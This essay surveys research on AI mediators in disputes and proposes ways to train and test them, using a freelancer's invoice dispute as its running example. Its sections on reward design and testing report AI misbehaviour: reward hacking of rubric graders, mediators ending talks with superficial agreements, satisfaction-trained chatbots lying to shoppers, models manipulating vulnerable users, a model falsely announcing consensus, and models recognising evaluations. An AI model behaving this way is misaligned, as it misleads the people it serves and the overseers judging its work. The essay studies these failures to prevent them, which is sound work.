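Both sides should accept the second agreement. It raises the total surplus from 1,700 to 1,880, but the freelancer's share rises only from 6% to 8%. The third agreement is the best that any AI could get her with these terms, because the company would prefer to keep the first deal at any price above 3,730. Even then, the company's share of the surplus is more than five times hers. A better model might find more valuable changes, but the company can always veto a deal that leaves it with less than it won in the first round.

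In the deception variant, the same procedure may well make the freelancer more satisfied with a fraudulent deal. She has signed for 500, and the AI adds quick payment and the source files. This leaves her 50 better off than under the first settlement, but still 2,950 worse off than if she had sued. The AI in the experiment read the transcript of the negotiation, so a similar system could ask which clause the company meant. But the AI in the experiment had the task of improving the deal, and an AI with only that task has no reason to question whether the deal should stand.

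The procedure helps her more in the hardship variant. Once the company has agreed to pay 1,800, she can safely say that her rent is due on Thursday, and the AI can propose payment on Wednesday. The procedure cannot recover what she gave up for lack of cash, but it may stop a slow payment from making her situation worse.

The two roles in the experiment were roughly equal, and the researchers told people that they were not competing for the bonus. These conditions are not a flaw, given what the experiment set out to test. The 87% acceptance rate is evidence that an AI can add to what the parties have, but it doesn't measure whether the weaker party had enough to begin with.

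### Calming a heated dispute

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, studied an angrier dispute. A buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing and refuses to give a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they are arguing about the refund, the reviews and who should apologize.

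The 164 human participants all played the seller, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, another recruit without professional training mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator. A small version of GPT-5 decided when the AI mediator should step in, and the full version wrote the message. Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided 100 points among the issues to show its priorities.

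Another model rated the emotions in the seller's messages on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before an AI mediator's message to 0.18 just after it, and positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Neither changed significantly after a human mediator's message, or in negotiations without a mediator at the points where a model judged that one would have stepped in.

The AI also seemed better at finding trades. It suggested one at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides' priorities differed most, which made trades most valuable, the parties' combined score was higher with the AI than with a human, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The same difference was significant for the sellers' own scores but not for the buyers'. The evidence that the AI helped is therefore stronger for the sellers,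 who were the accused party, than for the buyers, who made the claim.

The AI mediator did not clearly produce more settlements. The parties walked away in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Either the human seller or the AI buyer could end the talks, so the figures do not show how often a seller chose to give up the bonus of up to 3 dollars rather than settle.

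The comparison with human mediators has another weakness. The human mediators earned a bonus of 1.50 to 3 dollars if the parties agreed, depending on how much joint value the agreement captured, and no bonus if the parties walked away. The *Model Standards* advise professional mediators against fees that depend on the result, because such fees give them a reason to push for a deal. The bonus did not visibly lead to more deals here, but the experiment still compared the AI with untrained people who earned more if the parties agreed. A professional with no stake in the result might have done better.

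### Anger and a just grievance

Calming people down is usually sensible, because anger in a dispute often provokes more anger. In one of the experiment's conversations, a seller offered a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey. The buyer accepted but demanded the removal of the seller's review and refused to apologize. The seller then withdrew the offer, saying they did not "negotiate with customers like this", and the buyer walked away. The buyer might have got the refund if the exchange had been calmer.

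But anger can also show that a person will not accept a bad offer. Hale and Gratch mention earlier research in which displays of anger led the other side to concede, although it concerned ordinary deals, not disputes. Suppose the freelancer is furious, and the company thinks there is a 50% chance that she will refuse 3,600 and sue, which would cost it 5,200, but that she would accept 4,300. Offering 3,600 would cost the company 4,400 on average (half of 3,600 plus half of 5,200), so it is cheaper to offer 4,300. If a mediator soothes her until the company puts the chance of a refusal at 20%, offering 3,600 costs only 3,920 on average. The lower offer is now cheaper for the company, and she loses 700 even though the mediator never mentioned the price.

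How often this happens is unknown, and the experiment offers little evidence because a machine played the buyer, the party with the grievance. The humans who became calmer were the sellers, who correspond to the company in the invoice dispute. An AI that calms a defensive company may well help the freelancer. Testing whether it would also talk a wronged customer out of a good claim would require human buyers.

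One of the AI's proposals had the buyer post a short apology and accept a 20% store credit, while the seller changed the review. This is a reasonable compromise if nobody can tell who is right, but if the seller did send the wrong jersey, the wronged buyer would have apologized and lost most of the refund. The scoring cannot distinguish these cases because it measures only how far each side got what it said it wanted. However, the AI asked the parties to support their claims more often than the human mediators did, which is one way to find out who is right before proposing a compromise.

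The model's emotion ratings should also be treated with caution, especially those for fear. When the researchers compared them with human ratings of 50 messages, the correlation was 0.58 for anger but only 0.03 for fear. Fear is the most important emotion in the coercion variant, where a freelancer who stops protesting because the company has threatened to report her could look as if she has calmed down.

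Most of the professional mediators in an earlier survey encouraged people to express their feelings. An AI mediator could do the same, then pass on the substance of the complaint without the insults. For example, it could report that the company has held the freelancer's money for four months.

### Too much agreement in private sessions

An AI may harden a person's position in a private session. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 38 students prepared for a dispute between roommates about chores, noise and guests. Each talked privately for 8 to 10 minutes with either GPT-4o or a professional mediator. Both kinds of session increased the students' trust in the mediator and their confidence in a good outcome for everyone.

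The AI told students that they were right, or something similar, in 37% of its messages, compared with 19% of the professionals' messages. Afterwards, students who worked with the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (by 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who worked with professionals rated them as less important (by 0.36). Some students complained that the AI was "too positive". In a second study, new instructions to challenge vague answers and imagine the other side's view reduced the share of affirming messages to 17%.

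Some affirmation could help a timid party. The students who worked with the AI, unlike the others, felt significantly better prepared to stay true to their principles, and a freelancer with a good claim may need that. But the AI would presumably also affirm the company's manager, who might become more convinced that 3,600 is generous. If the freelancer believed in the invented clause, an agreeable AI might also tell her that she was being realistic about her chances. The students never negotiated afterward, so the study does not show who would have gained.

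### Simulated parties who insist or give way

In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) varied how assertive the parties were, but used AI models in every role. Their system, AgentMediation, simulated more than 14,000 mediations based on 330 real civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. In some, a party followed one of five styles from a standard questionnaire about conflict, such as "competing" (putting its own interests first) or "accommodating" (putting the other side's first).

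When no styles were assigned, all the parties accepted the final proposal in 82% of cases. Acceptance fell to 29% when one randomly chosen party competed and to 11% when all of them did. It rose to 88% when one party was accommodating and to 97% when all of them were. But groups in which everyone accommodated were less satisfied than groups in which everyone compromised (53.4 versus 58.7 out of 100), although their measured consensus was just as high. Chen and colleagues use the term "surface-level consensus" for this pattern, in which people agree to avoid conflict and don't voice their objections.

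This plausibly describes what the freelancer might do, and it is a warning to operators who judge a mediator by its settlement rate. But the evidence for it is thin. When the researchers repeated the test with a different model, the gap in satisfaction shrank from about five points to two. An accommodating party was also instructed to put others first, so full satisfaction would have been odd.

The simulations cannot show who gave way, because the satisfaction score is an average over all the parties. One delighted party and one miserable one score 50, the same as two parties who both answer "medium". The study also assigned a style either to one party or to everyone, so it never deliberately matched a competing party with an accommodating one, the pairing most like a pushy company and a deferential freelancer. The acceptance rates also don't show whether a competing party gets better terms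 in the 29% of cases that settle.

The main model, acting as mediator, cited only 30% of the legal provisions that experts had listed for each dispute, and 36% when it could look up ten relevant provisions. A party without a lawyer who relies on such a mediator to explain the law might never hear about the rule that helps them.

### Several users with one assistant

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model facing conflicting users may favour whoever writes more assertively, because developers train models mostly on conversations with a single user. A mediator with this bias might simply do what the pushier party says. The paper did not test for the bias, since its benchmark gave 26 models a shared workplace in which explicit rules already determined whose instructions came first or who could see what.

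In one test, four models saw users' job titles next to their authority levels. In half of the runs, the most junior title had the most authority, and the models were told in the prompt that titles did not matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the right instructions 64% of the time in these runs, compared with 70% when titles matched authority. The other three models' scores hardly changed. An AI mediator influenced by titles in this way could give extra weight to a message signed by a finance director.

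In another test, the models had to guard confidential information from people who had no right to it. Pressure and claims of urgency made little difference to how much they revealed, but persistence seemed to matter more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the secret from 99% of unauthorized users in its first reply, but from only 78% by the end of the conversation. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 fell from nearly 100% to 91% over ten rounds. GPT-5.2 never leaked anything, but it also failed to give many authorized users what they asked for. If a mediator leaked information under repeated questioning, a company could learn the freelancer's lowest acceptable price just by asking again.

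In the benchmark's meeting-planning test, Llama-3-70B, an old model, made an error that would be serious in a mediation. One participant had said plainly that Wednesday at 10:30 was impossible, but the model announced that everyone had agreed on that time and assured this participant that it worked for them too. An assertive party would object at once, but a freelancer who reads that both sides have accepted 1,800 might think she has missed her chance to refuse.

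### One junior and three seniors

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave some participants more power than others. They put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", to choose a candidate for promotion and a contractor. The instructions led seniors to prefer safe choices and juniors to prefer bold ones. Participants believed that the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus, but everyone received the same pay.

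Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI only raised its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also send private messages to the AI, which rewrote them and posted them as its own. The seniors could not tell which objections came from the junior, so the researchers expected juniors to feel safer.

Juniors whose views the AI passed on felt less psychologically safe, rating their safety at 3.2 out of 7, compared with about 4.2 for juniors without AI. They wrote somewhat more but felt more marginalized and less satisfied with the decision. The interviews suggest this was because seniors dismissed the objections, which seemed to come from a machine ("It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it"), and the juniors saw this happen to their own arguments. Juniors were more satisfied than usual when the AI raised only its own objections.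 The groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, whatever the AI did.

Only 12 juniors used the message service, and they took part in group decisions, where three seniors could overrule the junior. In a dispute, no settlement binds the freelancer until she accepts it. A company that ignores an AI's question about a missing clause may therefore get no deal, whereas the seniors lost nothing by ignoring theirs.

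The study is still a reason to be cautious about speaking for a weaker party. If the freelancer doubts that the clause exists, the AI could offer to raise the point itself, to pass it on in her name, or to help her put it in her own words. Several participants wanted an AI to support what they said without replacing it.

### What is missing from the experiments

None of these experiments put a lie or a threat into a mediated dispute between two parties, and studies that do so seem to be rare. Chen and colleagues came closest by having a model rewrite the background of simulated disputes to include misconduct, such as deception or deliberate rule-breaking. Only 36% of these cases settled, the lowest rate for any cause of dispute. But the misconduct was described in a case summary that every party and the mediator had read. A freelancer who doesn't know she is being deceived would be much readier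 to settle.

The usual measures of success would also not show the harm if someone did lie. The table compares the honest hard bargain at 3,600 with the fraudulent settlement at 500.

| Measure | Honest deal at 3,600 | Deal at 500 after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Did the parties agree? | Yes | Yes |
| Joint gain over a trial | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Her gain as she sees it | 100 | 500 |
| Her real gain over suing | 100 | −3,000 |

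The joint gain is the same because both settlements save the legal costs. A mediator who let the lie pass would score as well as an honest one on the first two measures and probably better on satisfaction. In *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026), the best AI mediator closed about a third of the gap between the parties. That consensus measure has a similar weakness, because a successful lie also narrows the gap. Only the last row shows the fraud, and researchers can calculate it only if they know each side's true fallback.

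For the same reason, we cannot use the experiments to choose between the four positions on what a mediator should do. When nobody lies and neither side is desperate, a strictly neutral mediator and one who protects the process will behave in nearly the same way, and there is no obvious weaker party to help. The positions differ on the 500 settlement, the immigration threat and the offer of 1,800. Researchers could build such cases into a game like the domain sale at little risk to anyone, because a deceived participant would lose a bonus of about 3 dollars, which the researchers could pay back afterwards.

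## How the behaviour could be trained and tested

A measure that misses fraud does more harm when developers train on it, because the model then learns to raise its score on that measure. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. The developer's choice of reward therefore determines how the mediator will treat the freelancer.

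### What the reward counts

The obvious way to train a mediator is to reward it with one point for every agreement. Chen and colleagues counted a simulated mediation as a success only if every party accepted, and a developer could easily use the same measure as the reward. A settlement at 500 after the company's lie would then score the same as one at 4,350, and the mediator would risk losing an otherwise guaranteed point if it asked for the missing clause.

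Scoring the parties' satisfaction straight after they sign is hardly better, since the deceived freelancer believes she has gained and the company really has.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on the immediate satisfaction of simulated shoppers, who rated the chatbots' advice before finding out whether the product suited them. A shopper's true result was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. During training, satisfaction rose while the average true result fell below zero, so shoppers would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two models had 8K screens, when neither did.

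The remedy was to show raters a simulated outcome of the purchase before they gave a rating. Actual results then improved along with satisfaction. In the invoice dispute, a simulated freelancer would rate the settlement only after learning the terms of her contract. The simulation has to show her these terms, because a freelancer who never checks them will stay satisfied.

Average results can also hide harm to particular people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models trained on feedback from simulated users, as few as 2% of whom were open to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest. A mediator could similarly learn to pressure only the people who never complain.

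The table compares four rewards that a developer can calculate in a simulation, where the real fallbacks are known.

| Reward | 500 after the lie | 4,350 | How a mediator could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1 | 1 | Wear the parties down |
| Joint surplus | 1,700 | 1,700 | Ignore who gets the money |
| Equal split (smaller difference in gains is better) | 7,700 | 0 | Push every dispute to the midpoint |
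| Informed consent (smaller error in her estimated chance of winning is better) | 60 points | 0 points | Coach her to repeat the right number |

Joint surplus is a sensible reward for training the mediator to find trades such as faster payment, but the lie does not change it. The equal-split reward does reflect the lie in training, but after deployment the mediator no longer has access to the real limits. If the company says it can pay at most 1,000 and the deceived freelancer says she would take anything, 500 is the midpoint of their stated limits. This reward also trains the mediator to steer the price, which is consistent with only the third of the four positions.

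The consent reward fits the second position best. After each simulated dispute, the developer asks both parties what they think a court would do and compares their answers with the facts. The reward should use the worse-informed party's score, because averaging the freelancer's error with the company's perfect answer would halve the measured error. A mediator could still raise the score by giving people too many explanations or by refusing difficult cases. The reward also has no effect on the hardship settlement at 1,800, because the freelancer understands it perfectly well.

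### What a failed negotiation should cost

Whatever the reward, the developer has to decide how to score talks that end without a deal. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) describes a typical choice for a model that sells things. Its reward is its own gain if a deal closes and a fixed penalty if none does, so even a poor deal scores higher than no deal.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of reward can undo some of the gains from earlier training. They first trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then increased the number of deals again but lost some of the gains in surplus. The researchers attribute this loss to a reward that did not distinguish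 a sensible refusal from accepting a deal worse than no deal, and they recommend an explicit penalty for accepting such deals.

A mediator's reward could make the same distinction if it were zero when a party is right to walk away and negative when a party settles for less than their real fallback. The settlement at 500 would then score worse than a breakdown, but the one at 1,800 would not, because her reservation value in the hardship variant is 1,500.

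One-sided rewards are much simpler and produce effective negotiators. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a mid-sized model rewarded for its own economic gains extracted more than twice as much surplus as leading models did. A mediator's training should include negotiators like this.

### Grading by written principles

A developer can have another model grade each conversation against a rubric (a list of written criteria), because no formula can measure most aspects of a mediator's behaviour, such as whether its questions sound like accusations.

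Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how reliable such grading remains during training. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) awarding the points. Every 25 training steps, three leading models checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied, and the researchers measured the share that all three rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

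The most common grading error, about a third of the total, was giving full credit to an answer that did only one of two required things. Suppose a mediator's rubric says "asks for the clause and explains to both parties what its absence means". A weak grader may award the point for the question alone, even if the company fails to produce the clause and the freelancer signs without anyone explaining why that matters.

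A stronger grader does not fix a bad rubric. Even with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who did not use it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. A mediator trained on a long checklist might likewise repeat a warning about legal advice in every message and make the one important question easy to miss.

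The grader's biases also affect the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grade as the sum of true quality, bias and random error, and lists wordiness, flattery and "self-certification" among the biases. A mediator could exploit the last of these by writing "I have made sure that you both understand" without having done so. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes an easy partial defence: leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. Leaving out 30–50% of the criteria worked best, but the rule against passing on threats should probably always stay in.

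### From a written rule to behaviour

Developers' published rules for their models are too general to settle what a mediator should do about a missing contract clause. Suppose an operator adds the rule "Do not draft terms that depend on a contract clause until someone has produced it." Putting it in the model's instructions may be enough in easy cases, but training can make the behaviour more dependable. This training usually has three stages.

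In the first method, people or models write example dialogues in which a mediator follows the rule, and the model being trained learns to imitate them. The examples need to include both disputes where the clause exists and disputes where it does not, or the model may learn that companies always lie.

In the second, the model writes two replies to the same message. A grader uses the rule to pick the better one, and training makes similar replies more likely. This teaches finer distinctions, such as the difference between asking to see the clause and accusing the company of inventing it.

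The third stage is reinforcement learning in simulated disputes, where other models play the parties. The mediator's earlier messages now affect the situations it faces later. In a common method, the mediator writes several replies at the same point in a dispute, and training favours those with above-average rewards. If passing on the offer earns 0.2, asking for the clause 0.8, making an accusation 0.4 and withdrawing 0.2, the average is 0.4, so training favours only asking for the clause.

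In *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used the first and third stages. They turned 972 mediations from Chinese casebooks into dialogues and labelled each of the mediator's messages with one of 11 strategies. A small model learned to choose the strategy, and a larger one wrote the message. This mediator succeeded in 69% of simulated disputes before training, 77% after learning from the examples and 91% after reinforcement learning.

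The reward came from a model that rated whether the situation had worsened, stayed the same, improved or reached a resolution. Wei and colleagues found that mediators sometimes exploited this model by ending the talks with a superficial agreement that left some claims unaddressed, which the researchers call "Short-cut Resolution". The trained mediator was also about 9% worse than the best untrained one at shifting the parties' attitudes, which the reward did not measure.

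A model also learns habits from the examples. One of the 11 strategies is deliberate vagueness, illustrated by a mediator telling a husband that there is "no need to dwell on who's right or wrong". That may calm a quarrel between newlyweds, but in the deception variant it would help the company, and a model trained on many examples where vagueness succeeds may not distinguish the two cases.

### Training an agent to be loyal

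The closest existing work on training an AI to protect someone in a negotiation concerns assistants rather than mediators. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 10,298 practice cases to train an agent to keep its principal's secrets and resist manipulation by the other side. The cases include haggling, complaints, applications and financial advice.

For secrets, the agent's reward was

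R = U − 0.5 × L

where U is progress on the task and L is leakage, both between 0 and 1. To measure leakage, a second model played the opponent. It saw only the conversation and tried to guess the principal's private facts. A judge then compared the guesses with the real facts, giving the more damaging ones up to three times as much weight. The agent therefore lost points for hints as well as for outright disclosure.

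For manipulation, the agent read a mix of sound and misleading evidence, then chose one of three options. A correct choice with well-supported reasons scored 1, a correct choice without them scored 0.5, and a wrong choice scored −0.5 or less.

| Model | Task progress | Leakage | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before and after training | 52% → 60% | 58% → 19% | 54% → 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | 58% → 63% | 37% → 6% | 59% → 71% |
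| Marin-8B, before and after | 51% → 62% | 57% → 13% | 52% → 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no extra training | 66% | 11% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5, no extra training | 65% | 19% | 84% |

The small models became about as discreet as the large ones, though they still made worse choices. The guessing opponent seems to have mattered, since leakage was 22.6 points higher when the researchers replaced it with a check of replies against a list of secrets. The two models tested against an unfamiliar opponent kept more than four fifths of their improvement. The remaining leaks mostly came from saying too much, as when an agent supported a reasonable request with a fact nobody had asked for.

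An agent might also keep secrets by lying. Huang and colleagues checked 500 replies from each model and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, about as often before training as after. That is reassuring about this training, although at a 3% rate such statements could still accumulate over a long negotiation.

With the chosen penalty of 0.5, a leak can raise the reward. Suppose the freelancer's assistant is keeping private her overdue rent (weight 3), her minimum of 3,500 (weight 3) and her wish to keep the client (weight 1). Revealing the rent gives a leakage of 3/7, or 0.43, which lowers the reward by 0.21. Task progress moves in steps of about 0.33, so the leak raises the reward overall if it gains even one step. This may be rare, because the judge also lowers the progress score when a reply weakens the principal's position.

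### From one principal to two

An AI that owes duties to both sides could not be trained with this reward as it stands. It has two sets of secrets to guard, so the simulation needs two guessers, one reading what the freelancer sees and one reading what the company sees. The penalty should depend on the larger of the two leaks. Otherwise the mediator could offset leaking the freelancer's secrets by guarding the company's especially carefully.

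The training against manipulation would have to change more. Huang and colleagues define the right choice as the one supported by material the principal has authorised, whatever the other side adds. A mediator cannot treat one party's claims as authorised and dismiss the other's. It has to check both parties' claims against the documents. Its practice cases should also include urgent claims that are true.

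The hardest change concerns facts that someone ought to disclose. *Loyal Agents* leaves out cases in which law or institutional rules require disclosure, such as earlier visa refusals on an immigration application. It also assumes that the principal is acting legitimately, which is not true of the company that invented a clause. Training that only rewarded secrecy would teach a mediator to protect the company's lie as well as the information it may legitimately keep private.

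Yang and Nyarko's approach has a similar problem. They describe their AI as an "information fiduciary", a third party that may not use or reveal what a person confides in ways that harm that person. Correcting the lie would harm the company, so in a live dispute the rule would need an exception for fraud. This conflict did not come up in their post-settlement experiment.

A reward for the second position could be Q − 0.5 × L, where Q is 1 minus the worse-informed party's error about the chance of winning, and L is the larger of the two leaks. Suppose the manager admits privately that the clause does not exist, and this is the only secret. If the mediator says nothing, the freelancer's estimate stays off by 60 points, so Q and the reward are both 0.4. If it reveals the confession, Q and L both rise to 1, and the reward is 0.5. If it asks the company to produce the clause and explains what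 its absence means, Q rises to 1 with no leak, and the reward is 1.

The third response gets the highest reward by a wide margin, as it should. But breaking a confidence also gets a slightly higher reward than staying silent. A developer who thinks confidentiality should come first would need to raise the penalty above 0.6.

### What existing tests measure

Yun and colleagues built *SoCRATES*, probably the most thorough public test of AI mediators. It covers eight kinds of dispute: transactional, healthcare, environmental, business-to-business, public policy, international, legal, and organizational. A model found five real conflicts of each kind on the web, and another rewrote them with fictional names. The researchers kept only disputes that simulated parties failed to settle in three attempts without a mediator.

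They then varied five things, one at a time: the parties' bargaining style, the number of parties, the length of their history, how easily they lose their temper, and their culture. This gave 600 conversations per mediator. The main score is the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator removes. If the parties reach a consensus of 0.4 out of 1 alone and 0.6 with the mediator, the mediator has removed 0.2 of the remaining 0.6, for a score of 33%.

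| Mediator | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 21.0 |
| Nemotron-3-120B | 20.4 |
| Solar-Pro-3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 15.7 |

The two commercial models were small, cheap versions, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best current mediators perform. Average scores ranged from 41 in transactional disputes to 17 in disputes within organizations. Two of the weaker mediators spoke up about twice as often as some of the stronger ones, but this had little effect.

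A model also does the scoring, and its ratings correlated at 0.82 with those of human experts. The experts were two graduate students supervised by a researcher trained in negotiation, not professional mediators. They rated how far the parties agreed, so the correlation shows that the model can track progress towards consensus, but not that it can recognize a good settlement.

*SoCRATES* does not test how a mediator handles exploitation. A party may be "competing" or "accommodating", but no version adds a lie or a threat, and the mediator never meets a party alone. Each simulated party has private weights for how much it cares about each issue, so the researchers could still have reported which party gave way.

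*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 737 hostile Reddit threads about subjects such as gaming, religion and parenting. Three models proposed principles that a good mediator should follow in each thread, a fourth merged the lists, and human annotators corrected the result. Twelve models then assessed the quarrel and wrote a calming message, which another model scored from 1 to 10 using those principles.

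This kind of grading can account for what a particular dispute needs, which a consensus score cannot. But the averages all fell between 7.8 and 8.4. GPT-5 scored 8.21, the same as Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Either the task was easy or the grader, itself a small model, could not distinguish good mediation from adequate mediation.

Li and colleagues asked the models to identify unfair claims, which is a step towards detecting deception. But their test does not include exploitation either, because people in a Reddit quarrel are not negotiating a settlement that one of them could trick the other into signing.

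### Four versions of the same dispute

A test for exploitation could start with 50 disputes, each written in four versions with as little else changed as possible. The last column is based on the assumption that the mediator should protect the process.

| Version | What the company does | What the mediator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Offers 3,600 and cites a clause that is in the contract | Pass on the offer and perhaps ask a question |
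| Hardship | Offers 1,800, knowing that her rent is due | Explain the offer and let her decide |
| Deception | Offers 500 and cites a clause that does not exist | Ask for the clause, and not draft terms without it |
| Threat | Threatens to report her to the immigration authorities | Stop the session and say why |

Someone who thinks mediators should help the weaker party would mark the second row differently, and someone who thinks they should stay strictly neutral would change the third. They could all use the same dialogues with different answer keys.

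Each dispute also needs a version in which the company is the victim. For instance, the freelancer could invent a clause that doubles the bill if the company pays late. The company would then expect to lose 70% of 12,000 and pay 1,000 in costs, so it would agree to pay up to 9,400, although its real limit is 5,200. If a mediator catches the company's lie but misses hers, it has learned to side with freelancers rather than to protect the process.

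The testers should also write every dialogue in two styles, such as fluent business English and the English of someone who learned it recently, and assign the parties' names at random. With 50 disputes, four versions, two possible victims and two styles, there are 800 dialogues per model, or 200 per version. In the fair version, which has no victim, each side is the harder bargainer in half the dialogues.

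The mediator should act through a fixed set of commands, such as "request document" or "end session", as well as writing messages. Bergemann and colleagues separated binding offers from conversation in this way, so that a program could read every offer without guessing. The testers could then measure six things:

- **Detection:** how often the mediator notices hardship, deception or a threat, as shown by its actions or a private log.
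- **False alarms:** how often it reports one of these in the fair version.
- **Strength of response:** which move it makes, from a question up to withdrawing or alerting a human.
- **Leaks:** how much better a reader who sees only one party's screen can guess the other's secrets with the mediator present than without it.
- **Consistency:** how often it responds in the same way when the victim, the names or the writing style change.
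- **Surplus:** what each side gains over its real fallback.

Detection and response need separate scores because a mediator may notice the lie and draft the terms anyway. The last measure should be used to compare versions, not as a target, because a mediator that leaves the price to the parties will allow some lopsided deals. If freelancers average 3,700 in the fair version and 2,500 in the deception version, the mediator is letting lies cost them an average of 1,200, regardless of what it records in its log.

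### How many dialogues are enough

Suppose one model detects the lie in 80% of the 200 deception dialogues and another in 90%. If the dialogues are independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.035

The difference of 0.10 is 2.8 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 dialogues per model, the same difference would be only 1.4 standard errors, too small for the testers to conclude that the models differ.

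The 200 dialogues are not fully independent, because they come from 50 disputes written four ways, and a lie that is easy to spot in one version is probably easy to spot in the others. If results within a dispute have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 dialogues provide about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the difference shrinks to about 2.1 standard errors. Adding new disputes therefore provides more information than adding variants of existing ones.

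However, both models face the same dialogues, so the testers can compare them dialogue by dialogue. Suppose both detect the lie in 155 dialogues, both miss it in 15, only the better model detects it in 25, and only the worse one detects it in 5. The totals are still 90% and 80%, but this comparison gives a difference of 3.8 standard errors, before adjusting for the related variants.

On the figures used earlier, an alarm alone justifies withdrawing only if the mediator flags fewer than about 3% of honest disputes as exploitative. If it raises no false alarms in 200 fair dialogues, its true false-alarm rate is very probably below 1.5%. With three false alarms, the true rate could be nearly 4%, so an operator should not let the mediator withdraw on its own judgement.

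### Simulated parties and model graders

Models are convenient test subjects, but they may not behave like a dishonest manager or a frightened freelancer. A model playing the company might refuse to lie, or confess as soon as the mediator asks. Testers can avoid this by scripting the lie and the company's first reply when the mediator challenges it. They should also run each dispute without a mediator. If the simulated freelancer signs for 500 in only 60% of those runs, she sees through the lie by herself in many of the others, and testers shouldn't credit the mediator for those outcomes.

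The choice of model affects how clearly simulated parties show the temperament they are assigned. Yun and colleagues told simulated parties how hot-tempered to be and asked people to pick the angrier one from pairs of conversations. People picked correctly 87% of the time when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the parties but only 70% when Qwen3-30B did. Testers should repeat at least part of the test with a second model in the parties' roles, and with a model that took no part in the mediator's training.

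Grading errors make real differences harder to detect. Suppose a grader counts 95% of successful detections as successes, but also 10% of failures. True rates of 80% and 90% then appear as 78% and 86.5%, and the gap falls from 2.8 standard errors to 2.2. A biased grader is worse, because it can create a gap where none exists. For example, a grader that mistakes blunt messages for threats will wrongly penalize a mediator for ignoring them.

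Fixed commands reduce the need for graders. Where a grader is still needed, people should label a few hundred dialogues, including some in each writing style, and the testers should report how often the grader agrees with those labels for each style. The testers can also swap the names in a transcript and have the grader assess it again. Any change in the grade is the grader's error, since the mediator did nothing different.

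### Models that recognise a test

A mediator might behave well only because it can tell the dispute is artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

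The invoice dispute would be easy to recognise as a test because its sums are round, the company tells exactly one lie, and everything in the file is relevant. Test disputes should include irrelevant attachments, spelling mistakes and grievances unrelated to the outcome. Ideally, testers would adapt the disputes from real cases with the parties' permission.

Testers can also vary how artificial the dispute looks and see whether detection changes. If a mediator catches 95% of lies in tidy cases and 75% in messy ones, it may be recognising the test, or the messy cases may simply be harder. Comparing false alarms could help to show which, because a mediator that recognises the test should also wrongly flag more honest companies in the tidy cases, while one that only finds messy cases harder might not.

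A more convincing check is to put invented disputes into the live service, where the mediator has good reason to treat them as real. The operator would have to play both parties, so that no real person negotiates with an actor.

### Checking real cases after deployment

Real disputes aren't labelled as exploitative or not, so someone has to investigate what happened. In the earlier example of 10,000 disputes, the mediator raises 1,350 alarms, 400 of them correct, and misses 100 cases of exploitation. Auditors who checked only the alarms would find the 950 false ones but none of the missed cases.

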